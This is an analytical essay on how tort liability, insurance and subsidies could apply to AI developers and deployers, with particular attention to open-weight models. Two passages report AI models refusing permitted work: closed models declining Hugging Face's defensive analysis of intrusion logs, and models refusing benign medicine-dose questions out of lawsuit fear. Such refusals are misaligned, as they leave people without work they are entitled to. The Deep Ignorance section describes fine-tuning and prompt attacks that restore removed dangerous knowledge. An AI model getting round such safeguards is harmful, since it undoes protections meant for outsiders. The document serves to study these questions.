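Suppose a cattle-raiser's third steer would destroy $3 of a farmer's crops each year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the crops, the steer is worth keeping only if it earns more than $3. If the law doesn't, the farmer will offer up to $3 a year to be rid of the steer, and the cattle-raiser must turn that money down to keep it. The steer costs the cattle-raiser $3 either way, so the herd ends up the same size. A fence would cost $9 a year, so the two will build one if the herd reaches four.

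The law still determines which of the two ends up richer. Coase's conclusion that it doesn't affect efficiency depends on his assumption that bargaining costs nothing. He called this assumption very unrealistic, because people have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it.

The choice of who pays matters most when the victim is a stranger to the developer. A developer and its paying customers can bargain fairly easily because they already have a contract, and the developer can pass on its costs by raising the price. But a pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudulent email has had no chance to bargain with anyone.

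### The cheapest precaution

When people can't bargain, the law can try to reach the result they would have agreed on. Guido Calabresi's 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents* proposed charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* calls this party the least-cost avoider, among other names. Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* calls Calabresi's book the most important work in fifty years on the theory of tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than broken contracts, from car crashes to defective products.

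Suppose the pensioner's bank could have stopped the fraud by spending $2 to check unusual payments, the email company by spending $5 to check its customers, and the developer by spending $50 on extra training. Under Calabresi's principle, the bank would pay for the loss, although the fraudster is to blame. The bank would then start checking unusual payments.

Courts rarely know what precautions would cost each party, and the parties may not know either. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa study accidents that either of two parties could prevent in *Least-Cost Avoidance*. If neither party knows what the precaution would cost the other, they can't predict which of them a court will hold responsible, so each may rely on the other to take it. Preventing many AI harms also requires precautions from both the developer and the deployer.

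### When the person responsible can't pay

The least-cost avoider may also be unable to pay what a court orders. Lawyers call such people judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this affects their behaviour. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, because a court can't take more than that.

In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses an amount of care, x, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident does harm h, the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. A risk-neutral injurer whose assets, y, are less than h minimizes x + p(x)y instead, and so takes too little care. The injurer also takes up risky activities that aren't worth their full cost. The model assumes that the injurer knows the odds, that victims can't protect themselves and that every victim can sue successfully.

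An invented example shows how much the injurer's wealth matters. A million people use an AI model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it to cause $1 billion in harm. The developer could halve that chance by spending $5 million on a precaution before release.

Suppose each user has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 billion of harm, which averages $1,000 per user. A user with $50,000 can't pay more than that, so the expected payment is five cents, which won't make anyone more careful.

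If the law makes the developer pay instead, paying for the first disaster would take everything the developer has, unless it has more than $1 billion. The chance of at least one disaster is 63% without the precaution (1 − e⁻¹) and 39% with it (1 − e⁻⁰·⁵).

| Developer's assets | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving | Spends the $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
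| $1 million | $0.63 million | $0.39 million | $0.24 million | No |
| $21 million | $13.3 million | $8.3 million | $5 million | Breaks even |
| $200 million | $126 million | $79 million | $48 million | Yes |
| Enough to pay for every disaster | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Yes |

The precaution costs $5 million and would prevent $500 million of expected harm, whoever the developer is, but a developer with less than about $21 million in assets would refuse it. If the $5 million comes out of those same assets, the break-even point drops to about $13 million, because a developer that goes bankrupt would have lost that money anyway. Arcee had about $20 million left after training its largest model, so a small developer could easily be on either side of a threshold like this.

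Even the developer with $200 million doesn't behave as it should. It would refuse a precaution that cost $100 million and halved the risk, even though the benefit to society would exceed the cost. It would also count the remaining risk as $79 per user instead of $500, and so might release a model that does more harm than good.

These figures assume strict liability, under which the developer pays whenever someone uses the model to cause the harm. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law required the $5 million precaution, a developer that took it would owe nothing after a disaster. Because the precaution would save the developer its whole expected payment, the break-even point would fall to about $8 million. Shavell proves more generally that negligence can make injurers take care even when they are too poor for strict liability to do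 so. But the victims of a careful developer get nothing, and the developer can ignore the remaining harm when it decides whether to release the model.

Neither rule has much effect on the developer with $1 million. Liability could ruin it, but a possible loss of $1 million is too small to make it spend $5 million, even if someone would lend it the money.

### Charging the manufacturer for the rest

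*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) studies products such as guns, which manufacturers can make safer and buyers can use more carefully. If buyers can pay for all the harm they do, the best rule makes only them pay. They will take care, and they will pay extra for a safer product because it reduces their own risk of a lawsuit, which gives the manufacturer enough reason to improve the design.

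Buyers who can't pay for the harm they cause prefer a cheap and dangerous product, and a competitive market will supply it. For this case, Hay and Spier show that the best form of strict liability makes the buyer pay as much as possible and the manufacturer pay the rest. Under this rule, which they call residual-manufacturer liability, buyers still take too little care, but the manufacturer chooses the right design and the price reflects the harm.

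In the AI example, the user who caused the disaster would lose $50,000 and the developer would owe the other $999.95 million. A developer able to pay that would take the precaution and add about $505 to each user's price, $5 for the precaution and $500 for the harm that remains. People who don't think the model is worth the higher price would stop using it, which is the rule's purpose. A developer that gives its weights away doesn't charge users for them, so it can't pass on these costs by raising the price.

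The proof has strict conditions. Manufacturers must compete and be able to pay any damages they owe, and buyers must be able to see how safe the product is. The proof also assumes that courts cost nothing and that every victim gets paid. Buyers may value the product differently, but they must all have the same wealth and be equally likely to do harm.

Buyers of AI services are not equally likely to do harm, and Hay and Spier show that the rule can fail badly when buyers differ. In their example, a product costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine per cent of buyers are harmless and value it at $12.99. The other 1% value it at $310.01, and each of them does $300 of harm. If only buyers are liable and none of them can pay damages, the price is $10 and everyone buys. This is the best outcome because even the harmful buyers value the product at one cent more than the $310 combined cost of production and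 harm.

If the manufacturer is liable, it has to cover an average of $3 of harm per sale, so the price rises from $10 to $13. The harmless buyers, who would pay at most $12.99, stop buying, while all the harmful ones stay. The manufacturer then has to cover $300 of harm per sale, so the price rises to $310.

Something similar could happen with AI. An attacker who expects to steal millions will pay an extra $505, but a student won't. The rule works better if harmful users are the first to leave when the price rises. People who misuse a model for fun may do so, but professional criminals probably won't.

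Differences in wealth cause another problem. Buyers who can pay for the harm they cause don't want to pay a price that also covers harm by other buyers, so manufacturers attract them with products that are safer than they need to be. If most buyers can pay, the waste from this extra safety outweighs the benefit, and it is better to make only buyers pay for the harm. Hardly anyone could pay for a $1 billion disaster, so this objection matters much more for small harms than for large ones.

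### Two proposals for AI

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, applied this reasoning to AI in 2024. He argued that if AI can do much more damage than its users could pay for, the law should make the party most likely to be able to pay liable, which will usually be the largest company involved in making the product. If the harms are small, the law should make whoever can do most to prevent them pay, usually the user. Erdil thinks most arguments about AI liability are really about how much damage AI will do. Some of that damage could be large, as the $1,000 attacks on Firefox suggest.

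One alternative is to make users of dangerous products buy insurance. Erdil objects that a person who steals a gun to commit a shooting will ignore the requirement. But a shop that has to pay for harm done with its guns has a reason to buy better locks.

Some people fear that developer liability would hurt small companies. Erdil, who argues for such liability, admits that the rule for large harms favours big companies. A big company can spread the cost of one disaster over many customers. A small one can buy insurance, but arranging it usually costs more per customer, so Erdil expects the industry to become more concentrated. The law would also have to stop big companies from splitting into small ones to avoid paying.

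Wealth alone is a poor reason to hold a company liable. Nvidia is richer than almost any company that trains models on its chips, but it can't filter those companies' training data. Shavell supports making other parties liable for an injurer's harm to the extent that they have assets at stake and can control the injurer's behavior. A developer has a lot of control over what its model can do, but much less over the people who use it.

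John Wentworth, who researches AI safety, would make manufacturers liable for misuse generally, including small harms such as deepfakes and faked reports. Any product with enough users will have some who are careless or malicious, and Wentworth argues that only the designer can do much about all of them at once. Wentworth gives the example of an aircraft, possibly the B-52 bomber, that had identical, adjacent levers for its flaps and landing gear. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake as they came in to land. The solution was to put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever.

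Wentworth also points out that making companies liable for a product's harms does not ban the product. If car makers had to pay for every crash, they would still sell cars, but the price would include insurance, and they would have a strong reason to invent more safety features like the airbag. Similarly, when the law made factory employers pay for injuries at work, they kept hiring and put guards on their machines.

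After critics objected that malice differs from carelessness, Wentworth suggested that a person who does harm on purpose should ultimately bear the cost, and that the manufacturer should cover what that person can't pay. This is very close to Hay and Spier's rule, and it leaves little disagreement between Wentworth and Erdil about large harms.

Erdil has the better argument about small harms. A rubber wheel solves a pilot's problem permanently, but a fraudster who runs into a safeguard will look for a way around it. The fraudster can also prevent the harm at no expense by not committing fraud. Lawsuits, meanwhile, are expensive. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) found that getting one dollar to the victim of a product accident takes, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses. Adding the developer to every $100 claim could easily cost more than the harm it prevented.

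American courts have been reluctant to go as far as either proposal. Hay and Spier report that lawsuits against gun makers over shootings have generally failed. Courts have also ruled that car dealers don't have to check whether a customer has a driving licence (Ramakrishnan 2026, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*).

### Harms too large for any company

After the first disaster, the developer with $200 million has nothing left to lose, so it has no financial reason to prevent a second. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes the same point in Noema about much bigger companies. If an AI system killed a million people, its developer would go bankrupt, and the company would be no worse off financially if the system killed two million.

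Weil's solution is to charge companies for disasters that could have happened but didn't. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview, he gives the example of a system that does limited harm but could have done far worse. When the developer released it, there was a one-in-10,000 chance that it would kill a million people and a one-in-a-million chance that it would kill everyone. A court would work out the expected harm from those risks and add it to the compensation as punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss.

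American regulators value a life at about $10 million. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion. With eight billion people alive, the second amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion. Weil would spread the combined $81 billion over all the smaller accidents that victims can sue for, so with ten such accidents, each would add about $8.1 billion to the developer's bill.

That would still bankrupt most developers of open-weight models, and the problem gets worse if smaller accidents are rare. If the chance of a smaller accident were only 10%, the award would have to be $810 billion to keep the expected payment at $81 billion. No company could pay that. Punitive damages let courts act before a catastrophe, but courts still can't collect more than a developer has.

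Weil acknowledges that the method deters only those disasters that tend to come with smaller, more likely accidents. A model that caused no accidents until it helped somebody start a pandemic would never have triggered an award before then. Weil also grants, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without making the disaster much less likely. The size of the award would therefore depend heavily on whether preventing the small accident would also have helped prevent the large one.

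A jury would have to estimate these probabilities after hearing from rival experts. Weil argues that juries' estimates don't need to be accurate as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low. That argument is reasonable for common accidents, where mistakes can average out over thousands of cases, but less convincing for human extinction, where experts disagree enormously and there will never be a record to check the estimates against. The law would also have to change, because American courts currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size relative to ordinary compensation.

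Wentworth opposes punitive damages because they can force a company to give up an activity whose benefits outweigh its harm. But Wentworth allows a possible exception for cases where most victims never bring a claim. Human extinction would be such a case, because nobody would be left to bring one.

### Can insurance cover the gap?

A small developer could buy insurance instead of keeping $1 billion in the bank, but the law would probably have to require it, as most American states do for drivers. Shavell shows that people who can't pay for the harm they might do have little reason to insure against it. If the person with $30,000 bought a $100,000 policy, 70% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victim.

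Compulsory insurance makes a developer pay the full expected cost of a release. In the AI example, a fair premium for covering every disaster would be $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it. A developer with $1 million couldn't afford either premium unless its users were willing to pay for it. If they weren't, the developer arguably shouldn't release the model.

Insurance makes developers more careful only if insurers can check their precautions. An insurer that can check will charge less for good precautions, but if it can't, a fully insured developer has no financial reason to take any. Shavell describes an electricity company with $200 million that has to insure its nuclear plant for $1 billion. The company might skimp on staff training that its insurer can't observe, whereas without insurance it would risk losing its own $200 million. An AI insurer could confirm that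 a developer had run a particular safety test, but it would have very little data on how much the test reduced the risk of a disaster.

General-purpose models are especially hard to insure. Ramakrishnan argues that people can misuse them in so many ways that neither the developer nor an insurer can foresee the range of risks. Courts have cited similar doubts about insurance when refusing to make manufacturers of non-defective components pay for defects in other companies' finished products.

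Weil estimates that existing insurance policies cover at most about $10 billion, enough to compensate for about 1,000 deaths at the value regulators place on a life. Under Weil's scheme, ordinary damages would cover harm up to the most a developer could show it was able to insure, and punitive damages would address the risk of anything worse. An announcement of a talk at Harvard (2026) describes a version in which the required insurance increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. This version would burden small developers less, because a university that released a harmless translation model, for example, would need little or no insurance.

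A cruder option is to require developers to hold a minimum level of assets, which Shavell (2005) examined alongside compulsory insurance. This would remove judgment-proof developers, but also many that could pay for the harm they were likely to do. Shavell's earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude a firm that had less than that but could easily afford the $100,000.

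### Dividing the bill

Most AI harms involve several parties who could have prevented them. Suppose a fraud costs its victims $10 million, and a court finds the fraudster 60% responsible, the email company 30% and the developer 10%. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the full $10 million from the developer, which can then try to recover $9 million from the other two. Some American states instead limit each defendant's liability to its own share. The developer there would owe $1 million, and if the fraudster had no money, the victims would be $6 million short.

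Joint liability works much like Hay and Spier's rule, because a solvent party pays the share of an insolvent one. It also gives victims a reason to sue the richest defendant. A small developer may benefit from that when there is a large deployer to sue, but if it is the only solvent party left, it could lose everything even if it was only 10% at fault.

The court first has to decide who is liable. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly fine-tunes a company's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient who gets the wrong diagnosis as a result. The university may well be liable, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the original developer liable unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. Weil would apply strict liability to every party whose own part in the work was abnormally dangerous, and negligence to the rest. Under this test, someone who removed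 the safeguards from a model that could design pathogens might face strict liability, while someone who adapted a cooking assistant to work in Welsh would not.

Hay and Spier leave open how far along a supply chain responsibility should extend. They discuss the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, in which Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people with a bomb made from fertiliser and diesel fuel and carried in a rented truck. They ask whether the fertiliser manufacturer, the fuel company and the truck company should all have been responsible. Each supplied something the attack needed, but none could easily have distinguished McVeigh from a farmer. The supply chain for AI is even longer and includes chip makers, cloud companies, download sites and the people who wrote the training data. The case for making a developer pay is stronger than the case for making a fuel company pay if the developer could have removed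 a dangerous ability without making the model worse for everyone else.

### Benefits that developers don't collect

A developer that pays for all the harm its model does, but collects only part of the benefit, will be too cautious. Suppose a model does $100 million of good, of which its developer collects $30 million, and $40 million of harm. Releasing it would make the world $60 million better off, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $10 million.

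Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection to strict liability, particularly for models with many uses. One of his examples is a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. The same lessons could help thousands of honest students, and a developer that had to pay for the theft might make the lessons worse for all of them. He also thinks liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market.

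Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, recommends subsidizing the kinds of AI development that benefit outsiders, so that developers would be paid for the good they do as well as paying for the harm. This solves the problem in theory, and Shavell has defended it too. Ramakrishnan replies that a general grant would not change how a developer treats a particular request. Even a generously subsidized company would prefer its model to refuse a question about safe doses of a medicine if misuse of the answer could lead to a lawsuit. A subsidy precise enough to reward good answers to individual questions would be almost impossible to run.

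Negligence handles this better, at least in theory, because a court can ask whether releasing the model, or answering the question, was reasonable given the likely benefits and risks. Ramakrishnan therefore prefers negligence to strict liability in most cases. But a judge or jury then has to decide how careful an AI developer should have been, often with a technology that its own developers don't fully understand.

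The size of the possible harm also matters. Unpriced benefits are a strong reason not to charge developers for every phishing email, but a weaker reason to excuse a developer that could have spent $5 million to prevent $500 million of expected harm, since such a precaution costs users very little.

### Did the model cause the harm?

Liability also depends on tracing the harm to a model. In the AI example, suppose investigators can identify the model in only one disaster out of twenty. The developer with $200 million would then save only about $4.8 million by taking the precaution, so it would no longer spend the $5 million. Courts sometimes make up for missed cases by multiplying the damages, but that wouldn't help here, because the $1 billion harm is already five times what the developer can pay.

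Even if investigators identify the model, the developer can argue that the user could have used another one. If several equally capable models are available, the victims may be unable to prove that any single release caused their loss. The argument is weakest for the first developer to release a model with a given dangerous ability and gets stronger for each later developer.

Developers also control much of the evidence. If a company tests its model for dangerous abilities and finds one, a victim's lawyer can use the results against it, whereas a company that never tested can say it didn't know. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits may therefore discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, even though society depends on them to find those risks. He recommends rules that let the government or independent experts check, before anyone gets hurt, that developers are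 doing this work.

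## What changes when the weights are given away?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't charge users for the harm they might do, turn away the dangerous ones, watch what they do or withdraw the model. Liability can still affect the developer's choices, but only those it makes before release: what to train the model on, how to test it, and whether and when to publish.

### A price of zero

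In the previous section's invented example, a seller that had to pay for all the harm would take a $5 million precaution and raise the price by about $505 for each of its million users. The higher price would put off people who had little use for the model.

A developer that gives its model away has no price to raise. Each new user adds $500 to the damages it can expect to pay and nothing to its income, so it can expect to lose more on a popular model than on an obscure one. Users have no reason to hold back, so someone who gets $10 worth of amusement from the model will keep using it, even though that use does $500 of harm on average.

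Developers that publish weights and also sell access, as Moonshot does, could try to recover the cost of damages from their subscribers. Those subscribers would be paying for harm done by people who downloaded the model for free. They could avoid the charge by switching to a cloud company that runs the same weights and doesn't owe the damages.

A seller can also choose its customers. Ramakrishnan mentions an OpenAI scheme that lets people verify their identity if they want to use its models for risky security work. A licence for published weights can forbid misuse, but Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) say such terms are very hard to enforce after release.

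The power to withdraw a model is also valuable. Without the precaution, the example implies one $1 billion disaster on average, although there may be none or several. If a seller withdrew the model immediately after the first disaster, there could be no second one, so the average would fall to 0.63, the chance of at least one disaster, saving about $370 million. With the precaution, withdrawal would reduce the average from 0.5 to 0.39, saving about $107 million. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this saving, though its honest users never have to worry about losing the model.

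### Would liability end free release?

Some people conclude that developer liability would end the free release of any model that can do great harm to outsiders. Under strict liability, they are probably right about developers with money. In the example, such a developer would face an expected bill of $500 million, with no sales revenue to pay it. A developer too poor to pay damages could go on publishing, so strict liability might stop releases only by rich companies, which can afford careful testing.

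American courts seem unlikely to go that far. The law imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, but Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally refused to apply it to companies that sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than to the people who use them. The Third Restatement, an influential summary of tort law, also excludes any activity in common use. As more developers publish models with dangerous abilities, it will become harder to call publishing them uncommon.

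A milder rule could still burden open developers more than closed ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that closed developers can cope more easily with vague liability rules because they control how people use their models. This is plausible, since a closed developer accused of carelessness can show a court its filters and the accounts it shut down, while an open developer can show only what it did before release.

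Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks developers who give their work away should still be liable for carelessness. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), he traces the belief that open-source developers are immune from liability back to charitable immunity, a now-discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits. Choi argues that the ordinary reasons for requiring care still apply when someone gives something away, even if the gift does the public a lot of good.

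In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) makes a similar case about ordinary software by comparing it to donated food and blood. Under judge-made common law, someone who gives away tainted food is as liable as someone who sells it. Legislatures later gave donors some protection, as the EU has done for those who develop free software outside commercial activity.

Choi's example of the danger is XZ Utils, a free data-compression tool installed on hundreds of millions of computers and maintained by one unpaid volunteer. Between 2021 and 2024, a group of strangers won his trust, pressed him to share control and hid a back door in an update. Another volunteer noticed the back door by chance before the update spread widely.

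The comparison with food fits some AI harms better than others. Tainted food is defective and injures the person who eats it, but when a fraudster uses a model to deceive a pensioner, the model is working normally and the victim isn't its user. Choi's argument refutes the idea that gifts are exempt from liability, but a court would still have to decide what care the giver owes to people whom someone else uses the model to harm.

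In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert argues that those who give software away should answer for the decisions they controlled. If someone builds a fraudulent website with his Drupal software, Buytaert holds the site's owner responsible. But the Drupal project should answer for how it handles reports of security flaws, because it controls that. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should answer for its decision to publish a model, and a download site should be responsible for showing where the model came from and checking that its files are intact.

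A developer could try to abuse this principle by publishing the weights and then claiming to control nothing. Nobel and colleagues warn that openness lets companies distance themselves from misuse and leave the public to bear the consequences. The developer's claim fails under Buytaert's rule only because the rule counts giving up control as a decision the developer controlled.

Choi and Buytaert would probably agree on most cases, because both would judge the developer by the care it took. A careful developer could therefore still publish for free. Free release would end only where the developer couldn't afford reasonable care, or where the model was so dangerous that no reasonable developer would publish it.

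### What can a developer do before release?

The best-tested option is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents related to biological weapons.

The researchers flagged documents using a computer-generated list of suspicious terms. In the strictest version, they dropped every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and let the harmless ones through.

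To measure the effect, the researchers tested the models on weapons-related but fairly harmless biology. On the harder form of the test, in which a model can't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the missing biology. The models still resisted this after 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred steps usually undo safeguards that developers add at the end of training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge at all. A hobbyist who adapts a filtered model is therefore much less likely to make it dangerous by accident.

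A determined attacker could train the model for longer. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, which would cost about $68 at $2 per GPU-hour, so even a much longer attack would be cheap. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get than computing time. The biology documents came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its data and tests, and collecting truly dangerous material could take more expertise.

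Filtering costs the developer little. The filter ran for about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which comes to about $5,800. If the cost rose in proportion to the data, filtering the 45 trillion tokens behind Inkling would cost a little under $500,000. Even several times this rough estimate would be a small part of the budget for a near-frontier model.

The method has two serious gaps. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and pasted the missing information into the prompt, though someone who already has that information may not need much help from the model. The experiment also provides little evidence about the largest models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models tested, and a model that reasons well might work out some of what a filter removed.

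Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models could still produce it. Fraud needs hardly any specialised knowledge, since a model that can write a polite letter from a bank can also write a fake one. Hacking is probably hard to filter out too, because much of the skill is ordinary programming, which many customers want.

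Modular training is a less proven alternative. The developer trains the model so that knowledge of a dangerous subject collects in a removable part, then deletes that part before publishing the weights. It can keep the complete model for customers it has screened, so one training run produces both versions. However, some of the dangerous knowledge may end up in the part the developer publishes.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for closed models, in which a filtered model looks up sensitive biology in a database that only trusted users can reach. This works because the provider controls the connection, but someone who has downloaded the model can connect it to any database.

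Developers can also release a model in stages. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it first published only a small version because it was worried about misuse. The largest version followed 264 days after the announcement. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for 11 days before it published the weights. During such a delay, the developer can still watch how people use the model and change its mind about releasing the weights, but it can do neither once the weights are out.

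Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers may eventually have to limit some weights to verified users and approved purposes. That would restore the seller's power to screen users, at least until one of them leaked a copy.

### Who pays the developer for the good it does?

Free models have benefits that their developers can't charge for. Nobel and colleagues give the example of teams in Nairobi or São Paulo that could adapt a powerful model for local farming or public health.

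Nobel and colleagues caution that free weights don't guarantee a competitive market, because a few cloud companies still control most of the machines that can run large models. Some of the benefit of a free model may therefore go to Amazon or Microsoft.

A price of zero distorts the decision to release a model. In the earlier example, the model did $100 million of good and $40 million of harm, and its developer collected $30 million of the benefit. If the developer gave the model away, it might collect only $2 million, say from consulting work and a better reputation.

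Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, describes a laboratory's interest as its profit minus χ times the harm, where χ is the share of the harm it has to pay for. Liability increases χ, but the formula includes no payment to the laboratory for benefits to outsiders. The seller in the example would release the model if it expected to pay for less than 75% of the harm ($30 million out of $40 million). The developer that gave it away would release it only if it expected to pay for less than 5%, although the release would make the world $60 million better off.

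With no liability, the same developer would make the opposite mistake and publish a model that did $200 million of harm and $100 million of good, because it would still gain $2 million. Commey adds that closed laboratories earn money by keeping models private, so they may withhold one that would have helped many people defend themselves.

A subsidy could correct the bias against useful releases, and it might work better for open weights than for hosted models. Ramakrishnan objects to subsidies because a general grant doesn't change how a developer treats a particular request. But an open-weight developer's main decision is whether to publish, and a government could pay directly for publication if the model passed safety tests. The developer might still train the model to refuse too much, and officials would have to guess how much good the release would do.

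### Does withholding a model stop attackers?

The harm that matters in deciding whether to publish a model's weights is the marginal risk, the extra harm compared with what people could do anyway. Buytaert would let a government block a release only if there were clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model made catastrophic harm that much easier.

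Commey assesses the effect of withholding weights by how long attackers and defenders each have to wait for a substitute that is good enough for their purposes. A state agency or a rich criminal group can steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one. Many defenders, such as small organisations and volunteers who maintain free software, can't do any of this. If attackers find substitutes faster, withholding weights delays defenders more than attackers.

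Suppose a group finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey adds up all its future years of access, but counts later years for less, at a discount rate of ρ. A group that waits T years gets e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years. Averaging over all the possible waits gives Commey's Proposition 1:

A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

A is the discounted access a group gets even though the developer withholds the model. It rises with λ, the rate at which the group finds substitutes, so attackers have more access than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster.

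Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. With a discount rate of 5% a year, permanent access from today counts as 20 years (1/0.05). If the developer withholds the model, attackers get 0.95/(0.05 × 1.00) = 19.0 years and defenders get 0.70/(0.05 × 0.75) = 18.7. The last row of the table adds opportunists, who would misuse a model if they could download it but would never find a substitute.

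| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Discounted years of access if the developer withholds | Years added by immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 19.0 | 1.0 |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 18.7 | 1.3 |
| Opportunists | Forever | 0 | 20 |

Immediate release would increase defenders' access slightly more than sophisticated attackers'. At Commey's own discount rate of 35%, attackers get 2.09 years of access and defenders 1.90 if the developer withholds the weights, so defenders would still gain more from release.

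Opportunists can easily reverse this conclusion. Suppose a year of access for defenders prevents as much harm as a year of access for sophisticated attackers causes. Release then has a net benefit equal to a third of a year of defenders' access. But opportunists gain 20 years of access, so they would cancel that benefit if a year of their access did one-sixtieth as much harm as a year of access for sophisticated attackers. At a discount rate of 35%, the fraction would be about one-sixteenth. The case for release therefore depends much more on how many new people would misuse the model than on the race between attackers and defenders.

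The result also changes if the model is more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model. After a year, 14% of attackers and 61% of defenders would still have no substitute. Multiplying these shares by usefulness gives 0.68 for attackers and 0.61 for defenders, so release adds more to attack than to defence.

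Commey's full comparison also includes the drawback of being unable to recall the weights, the benefits of open access, and how many defenders each policy reaches. It covers four policies: keeping the model under control, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing, publishing immediately with safeguards, and publishing with few restrictions. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing immediately with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31.3%, keeping the model under control in 18.3%, and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8%.

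Commey chose the ranges of the assumptions rather than estimating them from data, so these percentages aren't probabilities. With wider ranges, publishing with safeguards was best in 33.4% of cases and keeping control in 32.3%. It is more useful to see how misuse affects the ranking. Keeping control was best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter.

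The favorable result for safeguards depends partly on how many casual users they deter. In the main calculation, Commey assumes that safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though experts can remove them. That figure may be too high, because Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of advanced models without safeguards, which casual users can simply download.

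A head start for defenders works only if they put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders do this at a rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the attackers' yearly rate and μ is the defenders'. Commey assumes that μ is 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average. If λ is 0.95, so that attackers take about 13 months on average, a one-year head start would work 70% of the time and a two-week one 9%. If defenders took two years on average and attackers three months, even an unlimited head start would work only one time in nine.

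The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why defenders may need their own copy of a model. The company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 records of the intruder's actions using closed models through their APIs, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. It finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Nobody knows how often closed models refuse defensive work like this, and a closed provider could make exceptions for emergency teams it had checked in advance.

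The most important numbers in Commey's analysis are still missing. AISI measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking, but a particular criminal group may take more or less time to get a model and learn to use it. Nobody has a good count of the people who would attack only if they could download a model for free. Commey recommends that developers write down, before publishing a model, who would gain from its release, what substitutes those people already have, and what evidence supports each estimate. That record would also help a court decide whether publication was reasonable.

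## Is it better to regulate the developer or the deployer?

Regulating both the developer and the deployer is usually better, because each controls something the other doesn't. A weak rule for deployers alone can make products less safe, though only if the developer and the deployer share revenue in a particular way. Giving the weights away ends that sharing and strengthens the case for putting some duties on the developer before release.

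### How a weak rule can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it, say for medical screening. The government first announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both of them. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue. The developer chooses how safe to make the system, and the specialist can raise that level but not lower it. Customers pay more for a safer product.

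In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, s. If the developer brings the system to level a and the two split the revenue equally, the developer's profit is s/2 − a² and the specialist's is s/2 − (s − a)². Each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

With no safety floor, each company stops improving safety when a little more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Each improves safety by 0.25, so the developer hands over a system at 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5.

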